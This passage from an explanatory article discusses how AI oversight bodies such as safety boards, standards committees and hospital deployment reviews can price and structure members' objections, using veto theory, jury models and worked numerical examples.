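# Pricing objections in multi-stakeholder AI oversight bodies

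## What objections are and who can raise them in AI oversight

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often put important decisions before a group, such as a company's safety board, a committee that writes technical standards, or a panel that reviews a system before release. Members have different interests, and the group's rules usually let at least some of them object. An objection is a member's formal statement that a proposed decision should not go ahead as it stands. It may be recorded in the minutes and change nothing, or it may block the decision. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports how one objection blocked a bill in the US Senate.

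Pricing objections means deliberately setting what a member must give up to object. This decision is tied to others, such as how long an objection lasts and who can set it aside. Many constitutions let a president refuse a law, so their writers have faced the same choices for more than two centuries. Much of the vocabulary comes from those constitutions.

### Kinds of objection

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that reads chest X-rays and flags possible lung cancer. A board of five must consider it first: a radiologist, a nurse, a data scientist, the hospital's lawyer and a patient representative. The hospital hopes to start on 1 March. The patient representative objects because the vendor tested the model on very few people over eighty, and the hospital treats many of them.

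If the patient representative's objection is advisory, the board hears and records it, but it doesn't stop the decision by itself, though she may still persuade someone. If it is suspensive, it delays the decision for a fixed time, say thirty days, and then lapses unless someone renews it. If it is a veto, the decision stops until she withdraws the objection or another person or body sets it aside through a procedure called an override. The hospital's chief executive might hold the override power, or the other four members might hold it jointly. Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body whose agreement a decision needs. The patient representative is a veto player if nobody can override her veto, but no single member is one under a plain majority vote.

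If the board has not decided by 1 March, the default determines whether the model goes into use. Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for constitution writers, gives two opposite examples of defaults. In Argentina, a bill that the president has not returned within ten working days counts as approved. In Benin, a president's silence counts as a veto, which the legislature can then override. If the hospital board's default were approval, anyone who wanted the model could get it by keeping the meeting from reaching a vote.

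Writers use "suspensive" in more than one way. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* applies the word to any veto that the same parliamentary majority can overrule. Bulmer applies it to Ecuador, where nobody can override the president's veto for a year. The veto still has an effect after that, because the legislature then needs two-thirds of the votes to pass the bill. An objection that lapses by itself is weaker, since nobody has to assemble a majority to end it.

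An objection's formal label also doesn't determine how strong it is in practice. Bulmer reports that US presidents vetoed 173 bills between 1980 and 2012 and that Congress overrode only 16 of those vetoes, about 9%. The rate is probably low partly because presidents can see when they are likely to lose and avoid those vetoes. Even a veto that a bare majority can overturn may be decisive when the majority is divided, because the delay lets members change their minds without losing face.

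### What an objection costs

The price of an objection is whatever the objector must give up to object. It excludes losses the objection causes other people, so a veto can have almost no price even when those losses are large. If the patient representative holds up the X-ray model for a month, the vendor loses a month's revenue and some patients may get a later diagnosis, but she bears none of those losses unless a rule makes her.

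The price of an objection can be money, such as a deposit or the fee of an expert whom the objector has to hire. It can also be effort, as when the US Constitution requires a president who vetoes a bill to state the reasons, or evidence, if the board considers only objections that come with test results. It can be part of a limited allowance, such as three objections a year. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions a refined version, quadratic voting, in which members can show how strongly they feel by casting more votes, but one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. The price can also be standing with colleagues, who may listen less the next time or decline to reappoint a member who objects repeatedly.

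Every objection has a price, in the sense that the objector gives something up, even where no rule sets one. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) found that people outside AI companies need time, money, expertise and emotional labour to contest those companies' decisions. They need more where no established route for dissent exists. A board member has a seat and access to the papers, so she probably needs less effort to be heard, but she has a working relationship to lose. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes career penalties and lost resources for researchers who resist military uses of their work. Resignation may be the greatest sacrifice, because a member who resigns gives up the seat and the chance to raise later objections from it. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI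 ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

If a designer leaves price out of the rules, workload, rank and temperament will still make objecting harder for some members than for others. The hospital's lawyer can draft a memorandum of objection in paid working hours, while the patient representative does it at the weekend. Pricing therefore includes making objections easier as well as harder. The hospital could give the patient representative an analyst's time. It could also bar anyone from removing a member over the substance of a decision, a protection that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

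Bulmer's account of presidents suggests one reason to price objections. Presidents use the veto to extract concessions from legislators. Similarly, a data scientist on the hospital board with a free veto could hold up the X-ray model until the hospital funds an unrelated project. A price makes that tactic less attractive, but it also discourages a member who has an honest doubt and little time.

### False stops and false passes

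An oversight body can err by delaying or blocking a proposal that should have gone ahead (a false stop) or by letting through one that it should have stopped or changed (a false pass).

In this invented example, raising the price of an objection reduces false stops but increases false passes. Over several years the hospital board reviews 100 models, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a serious fault, and nobody can tell for certain which are which. At first any member can veto a model without meeting any requirement, and members do so whenever something bothers them. They stop 18 of the faulty models and 24 of the sound ones, which makes 24 false stops and 2 false passes. The hospital then requires each objector to submit an analysis of local patient data. Members now object only when they are fairly sure, and they stop 12 faulty models and 4 sound ones, which makes 4 false stops and 8 false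 passes.

The board may have become worse even though total errors fell from 26 to 12. The new price removed 20 false stops and added 6 false passes. Leaving aside the members' own effort, this is a gain only if a false pass does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false stop (20 divided by 6). That seems likely for software that sorts appointment letters, but it may well be untrue for a model that can miss tumours.

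The trade-off arises because members act on doubt, and they may doubt sound models as well as faulty ones. A rule that makes them quicker or slower to act therefore changes how many models of both kinds they stop. Bulmer describes the same dilemma in constitutions. If overriding a veto takes a very large majority, a small minority can block necessary laws, but if it takes only a small one, little restrains a majority that acts rashly or corruptly. Better information can sometimes reduce both errors at once. The hospital could, for example, run the X-ray model silently for a month and compare its output with the radiologists' readings.

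A strict voting rule can cause false stops or false passes, depending on what the vote is for. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) could bias a board towards inaction. If a release needs the board's approval, inaction blocks it, and the risk is a false stop. If the release will go ahead unless the board votes to halt it, the same threshold risks a false pass.

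### Stalled decisions and slow ones

The month of silent testing would delay the hospital's decision without stalling it. A decision has stalled when nobody is doing work that could change the answer and no rule forces a conclusion. A board that waits three weeks while the radiologist checks 200 scans is slow but has not stalled. It has stalled if the radiologist finishes, the patient representative keeps her veto in place, and nobody has the power or duty to call a vote, even if only a few days have passed.

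From outside, a request for information can look like an objection. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the company's controlling nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay to a model twice, and that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review. Counting only formal delays would miss those requests, but counting every request as obstruction would be just as misleading, since reviewers ought to ask for data. It helps to ask who is doing the requested work, when they will finish, and what result would end the objection. A member who responds to each new batch of data by requesting another has something close to a veto, even if the rules don't call it one.

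### Three kinds of oversight body

A safety board is a standing body that oversees how an organisation handles risk. The AI ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues compare ranged from 8 members (Google's external advisory council, which closed a week after its announcement) to 22 (Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content). Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. Employees who sit on a board get information more easily than outsiders do, but they are more exposed to reprisals, and management can disband an internal board. A safety board's charter determines what it can stop. OpenAI's committee, for example, can require measures up to halting a model's release.

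A standards committee writes technical requirements that many organisations follow. Its members usually come from companies, national standards bodies and universities, with some from consumer or civil society groups. The committee can delay a standard, and the European Union's AI standards missed their first deadline, but it does not decide on any particular product.

A deployment review examines one system before a company, hospital or public agency puts it into use. The five-member hospital board is an example. Reviewers tend to be engineers, clinicians, lawyers or security staff from inside the organisation, sometimes with outside testers. If their decision is binding, they can stop the release or attach conditions to it.

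One person can hold different powers on different boards. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. On the board of the OpenAI company, he is a nonvoting observer. The designer of an oversight body can also separate the right to object from the right to vote, or give an outside expert a vote on a single question.

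Many oversight bodies only advise. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews deployments, and the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses risks and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, kept this arrangement and added that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so these rules could change. OpenAI also plans a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025) described in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg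 notice, as an advisory group of cyber defenders.

Sahoo and colleagues think advice of this kind can do harm, because an organisation may treat a documented discussion as a substitute for a changed decision. They want binding vetoes with narrow triggers, appeals and protection from retaliation. The worry is reasonable, but their mathematical model does little to support the remedy. Without a veto, responsibility in the model becomes harder to enforce as more actors join the chain. With six actors and the default settings, about 13% of it is enforceable. With a veto, they assume that 100% is. The model also has no term for harmless projects that a veto blocks.

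Schuett and colleagues note that publicity, resignations, and pressure from employees and shareholders can also give advice force. They still judge binding boards likely to be more effective, though in 2023 they knew of only one, Meta's, and they expect many companies to resist creating others. Even a binding decision typically rests on a contract, so a company can ignore it and face a claim for breach. A company may also bypass the board by releasing a system or making a decision without the review that the rules require. OpenAI's leadership isn't bypassing its advisory group when it decides without it, because the rules allow this.

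### The choices a designer makes

Someone who writes an objection rule has five things to settle, and it helps to take them in this order.

1. Who may block? The hospital could give a veto to every member, to the radiologist alone, or to any two members who act together, and let the others object in an advisory way.
2. At what price? This depends on who holds the right, since a fee that a vendor's delegate would hardly notice could silence a patient representative.
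3. For how long? Thirty days may be enough to check 200 scans, and far too short to follow patients through treatment.
4. With what default? If the time runs out and nobody has decided, either the model goes into use or it stays out, and whoever prefers that outcome has a reason to let the clock run.
5. With what appeal? The rule has to name who can override an objection, on what grounds and how quickly. If the hospital's chief executive both bought the model and hears the appeal, the patient representative's veto is worth little more than advice.

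## Deciding how many members can block a decision

The hospital's board of five could let any one member stop the X-ray model, or it could require two or three to object together. A designer can also state the rule as the number of members who must agree, which is the form most of the theory uses. On a board of ten, one objector can block a decision if all ten must agree, but it takes three if eight must agree.

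### Bargaining costs and the harm to dissenters

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard economic treatment in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), chiefly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule before anyone knows who will be on the winning side, and work out how much that person would lose under each rule.

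One drawback of a decision rule is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against her wishes. This harm is greatest when any single member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a town where any resident can order street repairs at everyone's expense. Each resident gets the full benefit of a repaired street but pays only a small share of the tax, so the town spends too much on roads. The expected harm falls as more people must agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because she would block anything that hurt her.

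The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first as more members must agree, since the others can replace a member who asks for too much with somebody more reasonable. Near unanimity, they have nobody to replace her with, so each member has a monopoly on her own consent, which the rest need, and has reason to hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock include the bargains that never happen in this cost, and think it might approach infinity in a group of any size.

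If C(k) is the expected harm when k members must agree, and D(k) is the time and effort needed to get them to agree, the best k minimises C(k) + D(k). That number depends on the decision. Where a group could take away someone's established rights, C(k) stays high until almost everyone must agree, and a sensible person will accept a lot of bargaining in return for protection. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where changing one plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. By the same logic, the hospital board could let one member block a model that reads scans unsupervised and require a majority to block scheduling software.

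But requiring unanimity eliminates the harm only for people who have a vote. If the hospital's board had no patient representative, its members could unanimously agree on a model that served older patients badly. Adding a seat for a patient representative might then protect patients more than raising the threshold would.

### Why distance matters as well as number

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferred policies move further apart. A new veto player whose preferred policy lies between those of the existing ones does not make change harder.

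Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, use a simple version of this idea, with seven members at points 1 to 7 on a line. The example transfers easily to a review board if the numbers are the months of testing that each member wants before a hospital uses a new model. Under unanimity, any existing requirement between one and seven months stays in place, because every change makes at least one member worse off. If five votes are enough, only requirements between three and five months cannot be changed. A two-month requirement would be replaced, since members 3 to 7 all prefer three months and have enough votes to change it. Schulz and König use the term "gridlock interval" for the range in which no requirement can be changed.

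Adding an eighth member who wants four months doesn't change the unanimity interval, but adding one who wants twelve extends it from seven months to twelve. Two members who want one month and twelve months can deadlock over a far wider range than seven members who all want between three and five months. A hospital would therefore gain very little by cutting its board from ten members to five if it still required unanimity and kept both the vendor's delegate and the vendor's fiercest critic.

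Real members can also trade concessions on other matters, which takes time, so Schulz and König expect a wide gridlock interval to mean slow decisions as well as failed ones. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, objects that the underlying model has no delay in it, because a proposal either passes or fails at once. He prefers the simpler explanation that it takes longer to sound out and satisfy more people, and that members who cannot be outvoted feel less pressure to compromise.

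### A worked example with ten reviewers

Members who want the same thing may also disagree because each has seen only part of the evidence. In that case, requiring fewer objections to block a decision stops more bad decisions but also more good ones.

A board's ten reviewers independently examine every proposed release. Each reviewer objects to a sound release 5% of the time and spots a real hazard 30% of the time. If one objection can block a release, a sound one gets through only when none of the ten objects. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so the board blocks about 40% of sound releases. The probability that all ten miss a real hazard is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, so the board catches about 97% of hazards.

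If two objections are needed, a single objection no longer blocks a proposal. The probability that exactly one member objects to a sound proposal is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.315, so false stops fall to 1 − 0.599 − 0.315 = 0.086, about 9%. For a hazardous proposal, the probability of exactly one objection is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.121, so detection falls to 1 − 0.028 − 0.121 = 0.851, about 85%.

| Objections needed to block | Sound proposals stopped | Hazardous proposals stopped |
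|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 35% |

The best row depends on how common hazards are and how much more harm a false pass does than a false stop. With 80 sound proposals and 20 hazardous ones, requiring two objections instead of one removes about 25 false stops and adds about 2.4 false passes. That is a gain unless a false pass does more than about 10 times as much harm as a false stop. Requiring three removes only 6 more false stops and adds 4.7 more false passes, which is a gain only if a false pass does less than about 1.3 times as much harm. The two-objection rule is therefore best when a false pass does between about 1.3 and 10 times as much harm as a false stop. If only one proposal in 100 is hazardous, letting a single member block is better than requiring two objections only when a false pass does more than about 260 times as much harm.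 That is possible for a system that could cause a disaster but unlikely for most others.

The percentages for each reviewer can also change. If better access to test data raised each reviewer's chance of spotting a hazard from 30% to 50%, the two-objection rule would catch about 99% of hazards, more than the single veto caught at 30%, and false stops would stay at 9%. Fees and allowances target the 5% chance of a false objection by making members think harder before they object.

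The least realistic assumption is that reviewers judge independently. Reviewers who read the same vendor report, trained in the same field or talked beforehand will tend to be right and wrong together. In the extreme case, all ten always reach the same judgement, and the board stops 5% of sound proposals and 30% of hazardous ones whether the rule requires one objection or ten. If the ten share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, a single-veto rule stops 23% of sound proposals and 64% of hazardous ones, while a two-objection rule stops 7% and 58%. Correlation reduces false stops under both rules, but it reduces detection much more. Changing the threshold can't restore the lost detection, though recruiting members who look at different things might.

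When reviewers have different expertise, sometimes only one of them can see a problem. If only the security specialist recognises a flaw, a two-objection rule stops the release only when somebody else objects too. If nine colleagues each object 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, at least one of them will object about 37% of the time. The specialist may also persuade one of them. To avoid depending on a second objection, the designer could let specialists block a release alone on matters within their own field and require two objectors for everything else.

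Correlation also affects how much to trust a board when nobody objects. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard models of collective verdicts treat judges' evidence as independent, so each additional vote to convict makes guilt more likely. If someone may have captured the panel, unanimity is weaker evidence, because a captured panel would vote unanimously too. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom every judge had voted to convict. A hospital needn't reject a model because every reviewer approves it, but ten approvals from reviewers the vendor chose are weak evidence that the model is safe.

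### When members vote strategically

So far the reviewers have voted according to what they saw. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer asked what happens when jurors also consider what the other votes imply. They found that requiring unanimity to convict can lead juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than other rules do. A release that every reviewer must approve has the same structure, with releasing a faulty system corresponding to convicting an innocent person.

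In a simple example, six reviewers each run a private test that is right 70% of the time, and any one of them can block a release. Half of all systems are faulty. The reviewers vote without talking to each other, and they consider releasing a faulty system as bad as blocking a sound one. If they all vote according to their own tests, the board releases less than 0.1% of faulty systems, because all six tests would have to be wrong, but it also blocks 88% of sound ones.

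A reviewer with a bad test result has reason to think again. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other five have all approved. If they voted honestly, that means five good results against her one bad one, and the odds are about 30 to 1 that the system is sound. She should approve. But if everyone reasons this way, approvals stop carrying any information, so that can't be stable either. The stable point, a Nash equilibrium, is one where no reviewer can do better by changing only her own vote. Here a reviewer with a bad result approves with some probability *s*, such that five approvals exactly balance her own bad result:

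(3/7) × [(0.7 + 0.3*s*) / (0.3 + 0.7*s*)]⁵ = 1

This gives *s* of about 0.65. The board now releases 19% of faulty systems and blocks 48% of sound ones. If four approvals out of six were enough, honest voting would be stable, and the board would release 7% of faulty systems and block 26% of sound ones. Unanimity leads to more errors of both kinds, even though it looks like the more cautious rule.

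Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the result depends on leaving out two features of real juries, mistrials and discussion. If a mistrial is possible because acquittal also needs unanimity, a juror's vote matters both when the other five all want to convict and when they all want to acquit, so she can no longer assume that the rest lean towards guilt. If jurors can talk before voting, those who want roughly the same thing can share what they saw and vote on the pooled evidence. Coughlan shows that, with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

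*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1997) tested the theory in a laboratory. The experimenters chose one of two jars, and each member of a group of three or six privately drew a coloured ball that pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar had been chosen. The theory predicts that under unanimity, people whose ball suggests "innocent" will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The subjects did so a little over a third of the time in threes and just under half the time in sixes, so many people do seem to vote strategically.

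In the experiment, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory predicts the opposite for groups of six, with wrongful convictions 19% of the time under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. The shortfall in individual votes to convict also matters a lot, because the six probabilities multiply. If people who draw an "innocent" ball vote to convict half the time instead of 65% of the time, wrongful convictions drop from 19% to roughly 8%.

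The experiment makes the original warning less alarming for an oversight board, but the warning still applies. Reviewers who think "the others have approved, so they must know something" are familiar, and the danger is greatest when members vote on an emailed form without discussion. Coughlan's remedy also depends on members sharing their doubts. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. A board that gives every member a veto should probably have members write down their findings before they learn how anyone else will vote.

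### Vetoes and speed in European lawmaking

Most of the field evidence on speed comes from the Council of the European Union (EU), where ministers from member governments decide on laws that the European Commission proposes. Some treaty articles require unanimity, which gives every government a veto. Others allow a qualified majority, which meant about five-sevenths of the weighted votes at the time of the early studies.

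Schulz and König followed 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1994. Half of them took more than 156 days, and one, on exemptions from value added tax, took 3,626. After controlling for policy area, type of law and year, they estimate that proposals under unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those under majority rule. A formal role for the European Parliament lengthened the process by 286%. Majority rule made a decision more likely early on, but once a proposal had been waiting for more than 300 days, its chance of an imminent decision was about the same under both rules.

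*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub, 1999) looked only at directives, which are laws that each country must put into effect through its own legislation, and found a much less steady effect. It covers 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. Until 1979, those open to a qualified majority took 74% less time than those under unanimity. After that, the difference was only 13%. The number of governments rose from nine to ten in 1981 and to twelve in 1986, with no detectable effect on speed under either rule.

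Golub attributes the change in 1979 to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct decisions until Britain got money back from the common budget. Proposals took 38% longer under unanimity and 362% longer under majority rule. This fits Tsebelis well, because one government with distant views may have slowed decisions considerably, while adding three governments had no visible effect. But Golub's variable marks every proposal from 1979 onwards, so it can't separate Thatcher's effect from that of anything else that changed at the time.

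A majority rule may also lose its effect if members stop using it. Golub estimates that majority-rule decisions slowed by 91% after the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, and suggests that governments had gone back to waiting for consensus. The estimate is shaky, since in two of three versions of the model it misses even the loosest conventional level of statistical significance. But a chair who never calls a vote in effect gives every member a veto, whatever the charter says. Standards bodies run the same risk, even though their consensus rules usually tolerate some dissent.

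The two studies disagree partly because they timed different kinds of legislation. Directives made up less than a fifth of EU laws, and more than two-thirds of Schulz and König's cases concerned agriculture or trade. Golub criticised an earlier version of their work for mixing routine measures with contentious ones. They replied that Golub had failed to control for policy area.

Häge's later study casts doubt on both estimates. It compares laws from 2005 to 2011 in areas where the Lisbon Treaty changed the rules with laws in areas where the rules stayed the same. Giving the Parliament equal powers more than doubled the time the Council took. The study could not isolate the effect of the voting rule, because the Parliament usually gained power at the same time as governments lost their veto. Häge thinks the same problem probably affected the earlier studies and that their statistical methods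 hid it. It is still plausible that vetoes slow decisions, but the figure of 4.8 is not reliable enough to use in planning a hospital board. All three studies also measure only time, so they don't show whether the slower laws were better.

### The Polish liberum veto

The best-known case of giving every member a veto is the liberum veto in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. A single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had already agreed. Historians usually date the first use to 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country.

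The veto was only one reason for that collapse. The Commonwealth also had a weak crown, very powerful magnates and neighbours with large armies, and no similar state without a veto exists for comparison. Still, some of the damage came from details that a designer can avoid. An objection to one law voided all the others from the same session, so a deputy could threaten far more than the law in dispute, and nobody could override the objection. A foreign government could also stop a reform by bribing one deputy, whereas a two-objector rule would have made it find and bribe two.

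Deputies could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn association for an emergency. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority, so the state kept some ability to act, but only by suspending its normal procedure. An AI company whose board can never agree will likewise be tempted to label an ordinary release as urgent.

### Strong vetoes and stacked committees

Competition is still a reason to give members a blocking power, according to Sahoo and colleagues, whose 2026 proposal concerns military uses of AI research. A university that turns down military money loses the grant to a less careful rival, so restraint stays rare even if most people involved would prefer more of it. With the default values in their model, voluntary restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model again simply assumes that a veto works, but the argument about competition is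 sound. A member who can only advise is asking her organisation to accept a loss that its competitors may not share.

Sahoo and colleagues would apply the veto to the transfer and deployment of research, but not to inquiry or publication. They also want the communities most exposed to the harm to hold the veto, with the same decision-making power as technical experts. In Tsebelis's terms, this deliberately adds a veto player whose preferences are far from those of the other members. A wider range of proposals will stall as a result, which may be what a designer wants for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and call for studies of real veto decisions.

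They cite nuclear inspections and the boards that review medical research, among others, as precedents. Inspections are a poor match, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach but needs governments to act on it. The medical boards are a closer match, because in the United States, research that falls under the federal rules can't start without a board's approval. But the board decides by a majority of the members present, so no single member has a veto.

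That distinction helps with the opposite complaint, that too many bodies can block a project. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven oversight structures for generative AI, including a governance committee, an ethics committee, technology assessment and a team to handle reputational damage. If each can delay or block, a project must pass them all in turn, and any one objection stops it. The essay adds that responsibility gets lost because each committee assumes another has done the careful checking. It accepts that health care and finance may need deliberate friction.

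The essay gives no measured delays, and it assumes that all seven bodies could block. But simple arithmetic supports its argument. If seven bodies each wrongly stop 5% of sound proposals, and do so independently, together they stop 30%. If each meets monthly and a proposal goes to them one after another, it will spend about three and a half months just waiting for meetings, even if nobody objects. And if every body relies on the others to look closely, their judgements lose the independence that would make seven checks better than one at catching hazards.

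Sahoo and colleagues worry about organisations where nobody can block a decision, while Stanford Law School's essay is concerned with organisations where nobody can approve one. A hospital could address both problems by giving one board the power to stop a model and requiring two members to agree before it does so, except that a specialist who finds a fault in their own field could stop the model alone.

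## Setting what an objector must pay

A hospital's rule that two members must agree to stop a model determines who can block it, but how readily they do so depends largely on what they give up and gain by objecting. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate the price at which someone would object only when the objection does more good than harm.

### A price for each objector

Suppose an objection stops a release and so prevents an expected harm H, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The delay costs other people D. Ideally, someone would object whenever H is greater than D, and never otherwise. But the objector bears only a share *s* of the harm. She also gains *b* privately from the delay, spends *k* on preparing her case and pays a price *p*. Objecting leaves her better off when

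*s*H + *b* − *k* − *p* > 0

which is the same as H > (*p* + *k* − *b*)/*s*. For that threshold to equal D, the price has to be

*p* = *s*D + *b* − *k*

Multiplying D by *s* shrinks the cost of delay to the same scale as the harm the objector feels. Adding *b* removes her profit from the delay, and subtracting *k* credits her for what she has already spent.

Suppose delaying a release costs others $10 million. One possible objector is a rival company that the faulty product would not harm, so *s* = 0. It can reuse an old memorandum, so *k* = 0, and it would make an extra $2 million in sales during the delay. Its price is $2 million. Another possible objector is a patients' group whose members would bear a thousandth of the harm. It gains nothing from delay and would have to pay an outside expert $50,000. Its price is $10,000 − $50,000 = −$40,000, so it should receive $40,000 for objecting.

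Without that money, the group objects only when the expected harm is above $50 million, so nobody challenges harms between $10 million and $50 million. Charging everyone the same fee makes this worse, even when the fee is far too low to affect the rival.

| Fee for everyone | Does the rival object? | The group objects when expected harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | $50 million |
| $100,000 | Always | $150 million |
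| $1 million | Always | $1.05 billion |
| $2 million | Indifferent | $2.05 billion |

A uniform fee can therefore be too low for one objector and too high for another. With a $1 million fee, the rival still makes $1 million from every delay, while the group stays silent about a harm a hundred times greater than the cost of waiting.

The rival's case also shows a limit of the formula. Because the rival bears none of the harm, it never takes H into account. It objects to every release when the price is below $2 million and to none when the price is higher, so no flat price can make it object only to dangerous releases. To learn what the rival knows, a designer has to make the price depend on whether the objection turns out to be sound.

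### What the designer can't see

The designer can set the price without knowing H. This is useful because the board exists precisely because nobody is sure how dangerous the system is. The other quantities are still hard to estimate. The proposal's supporters usually know most about D but have a reason to exaggerate it. Objectors have a reason to hide *b* and inflate *k*, although receipts can help verify *k*. For an employee who expects to lose a promotion by objecting, *b* is negative, which lowers the right price further.

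The share *s* is harder to determine than it looks, because people care about harm to others. An activist who counts every injury to patients as her own, and gives no weight to the cost of delay, has *s* = 1. With the same $50,000 of expenses, her price under the formula would be $9.95 million, which no board could collect. But if a member also feels a share *t* of the cost of delay, the price becomes (*s* − *t*)D + *b* − *k*. When *s* and *t* are equal, the first term is zero, and the board only has to offset her private gain and cover her expenses. Choosing members who care about both patients and delay may therefore work better than designing a clever fee.

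The formula is also sensitive to errors in *k* when *s* is small. For the patients' group, an error of $10,000 moves the threshold by $10 million. If the group actually spends $60,000 and still receives $40,000, it will object only when the harm is above $20 million, twice the correct threshold. If it spends $40,000, the payment covers its full cost and it will object to any harm. The formula is therefore better for deciding who should pay and who needs help than for working out exact amounts.

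Cohen and Suzor reach a similar conclusion without the algebra. They argue that firms wanting wider participation will probably have to cover its direct costs for people who are not already involved, and invest in the organisations that represent them. Paying for an analyst to help the patient representative is safer than paying the representative a lump sum for each objection, because she then can't profit by objecting more often.

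### Fees, bonds and loser-pays rules

A fee is certain and easy to collect, but it costs the same whether the objection is excellent or worthless. A bond is a deposit that the objector gets back if the objection succeeds and forfeits if it fails. Under a loser-pays rule, an unsuccessful objector covers some of the costs the objection caused, and the amount may be unknown in advance.

Bonds can solve the problem of the rival with no stake in the harm. Suppose the rival gains $2 million from delay but must post a $4 million bond, which it forfeits if a panel later rejects its objection. With a 90% chance of winning, it expects to forfeit $400,000, so it objects. With a 20% chance, it expects to forfeit $3.2 million, so it stays quiet. It expects to profit from objecting only if its chance of winning is above 50%. The bond therefore gives the rival a reason to reveal serious faults in its competitor's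 product and keep weak complaints to itself, even though it cares only about sales.

This depends on the panel recognising a sound objection. A security specialist may suspect that a model would help attackers in a way that no existing test can confirm. She might be right but have only a 20% chance of proving it, in which case the bond deters her as well as the rival with a baseless objection. The problem is particularly serious for new kinds of AI system, because the evidence tends to arrive after release. One remedy is to return the bond even when an objection is not proven, as long as it had a reasonable basis.

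A loser-pays rule can deter a public-interest group from objecting even when its case is strong. Suppose the patients' group is 90% sure of winning, the expected harm is $100 million, of which the group's own stake is $100,000, and the group must pay the full $10 million cost of delay if it loses. By objecting, it expects to gain $90,000, spend $50,000 and pay $1 million in delay costs, so it will keep quiet about a harm ten times the cost of delay. The group pays for the delay if it loses but isn't paid for the harm it prevents if it wins. Reimbursing successful objectors reduces this imbalance, but in this example even full reimbursement of the $50,000 would leave the group with an expected loss of more than $900,000.

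A bond caps the objector's loss, but the objector has to provide the money upfront. A large vendor can easily set aside $100,000 for six months, while a charity might have to cancel planned work to do so, even if it is certain to get the money back.

### Reasons and evidence

Many bodies require effort from objectors instead of money. Standards committees, for example, commonly ask members to give reasons for negative votes. Writing a page of reasons is easier for someone who has them than for someone who is stalling, so the requirement discourages stalling more than sincere objection. The reasons also show supporters what they could fix in the proposal.

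Requiring evidence costs more than charging a fee. A requirement to produce test results raises *k*, and raising *k* by $50,000 deters an objector as much as a $50,000 fee would. But somebody can spend the fee on something useful, while unneeded effort is wasted. By requiring an analysis of local patient data, the hospital board reduced false stops but increased false passes.

It is usually fairest to divide the work according to who holds the information. The patient representative can point out that the vendor tested its X-ray model on very few people over eighty, but only the vendor has the full test records. The board could ask her for a specific, plausible concern and then require the vendor to answer it with data. If she had to prove the fault before seeing the records, the vendor could protect a weak product by keeping poor records or none.

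### Protests over US government contracts

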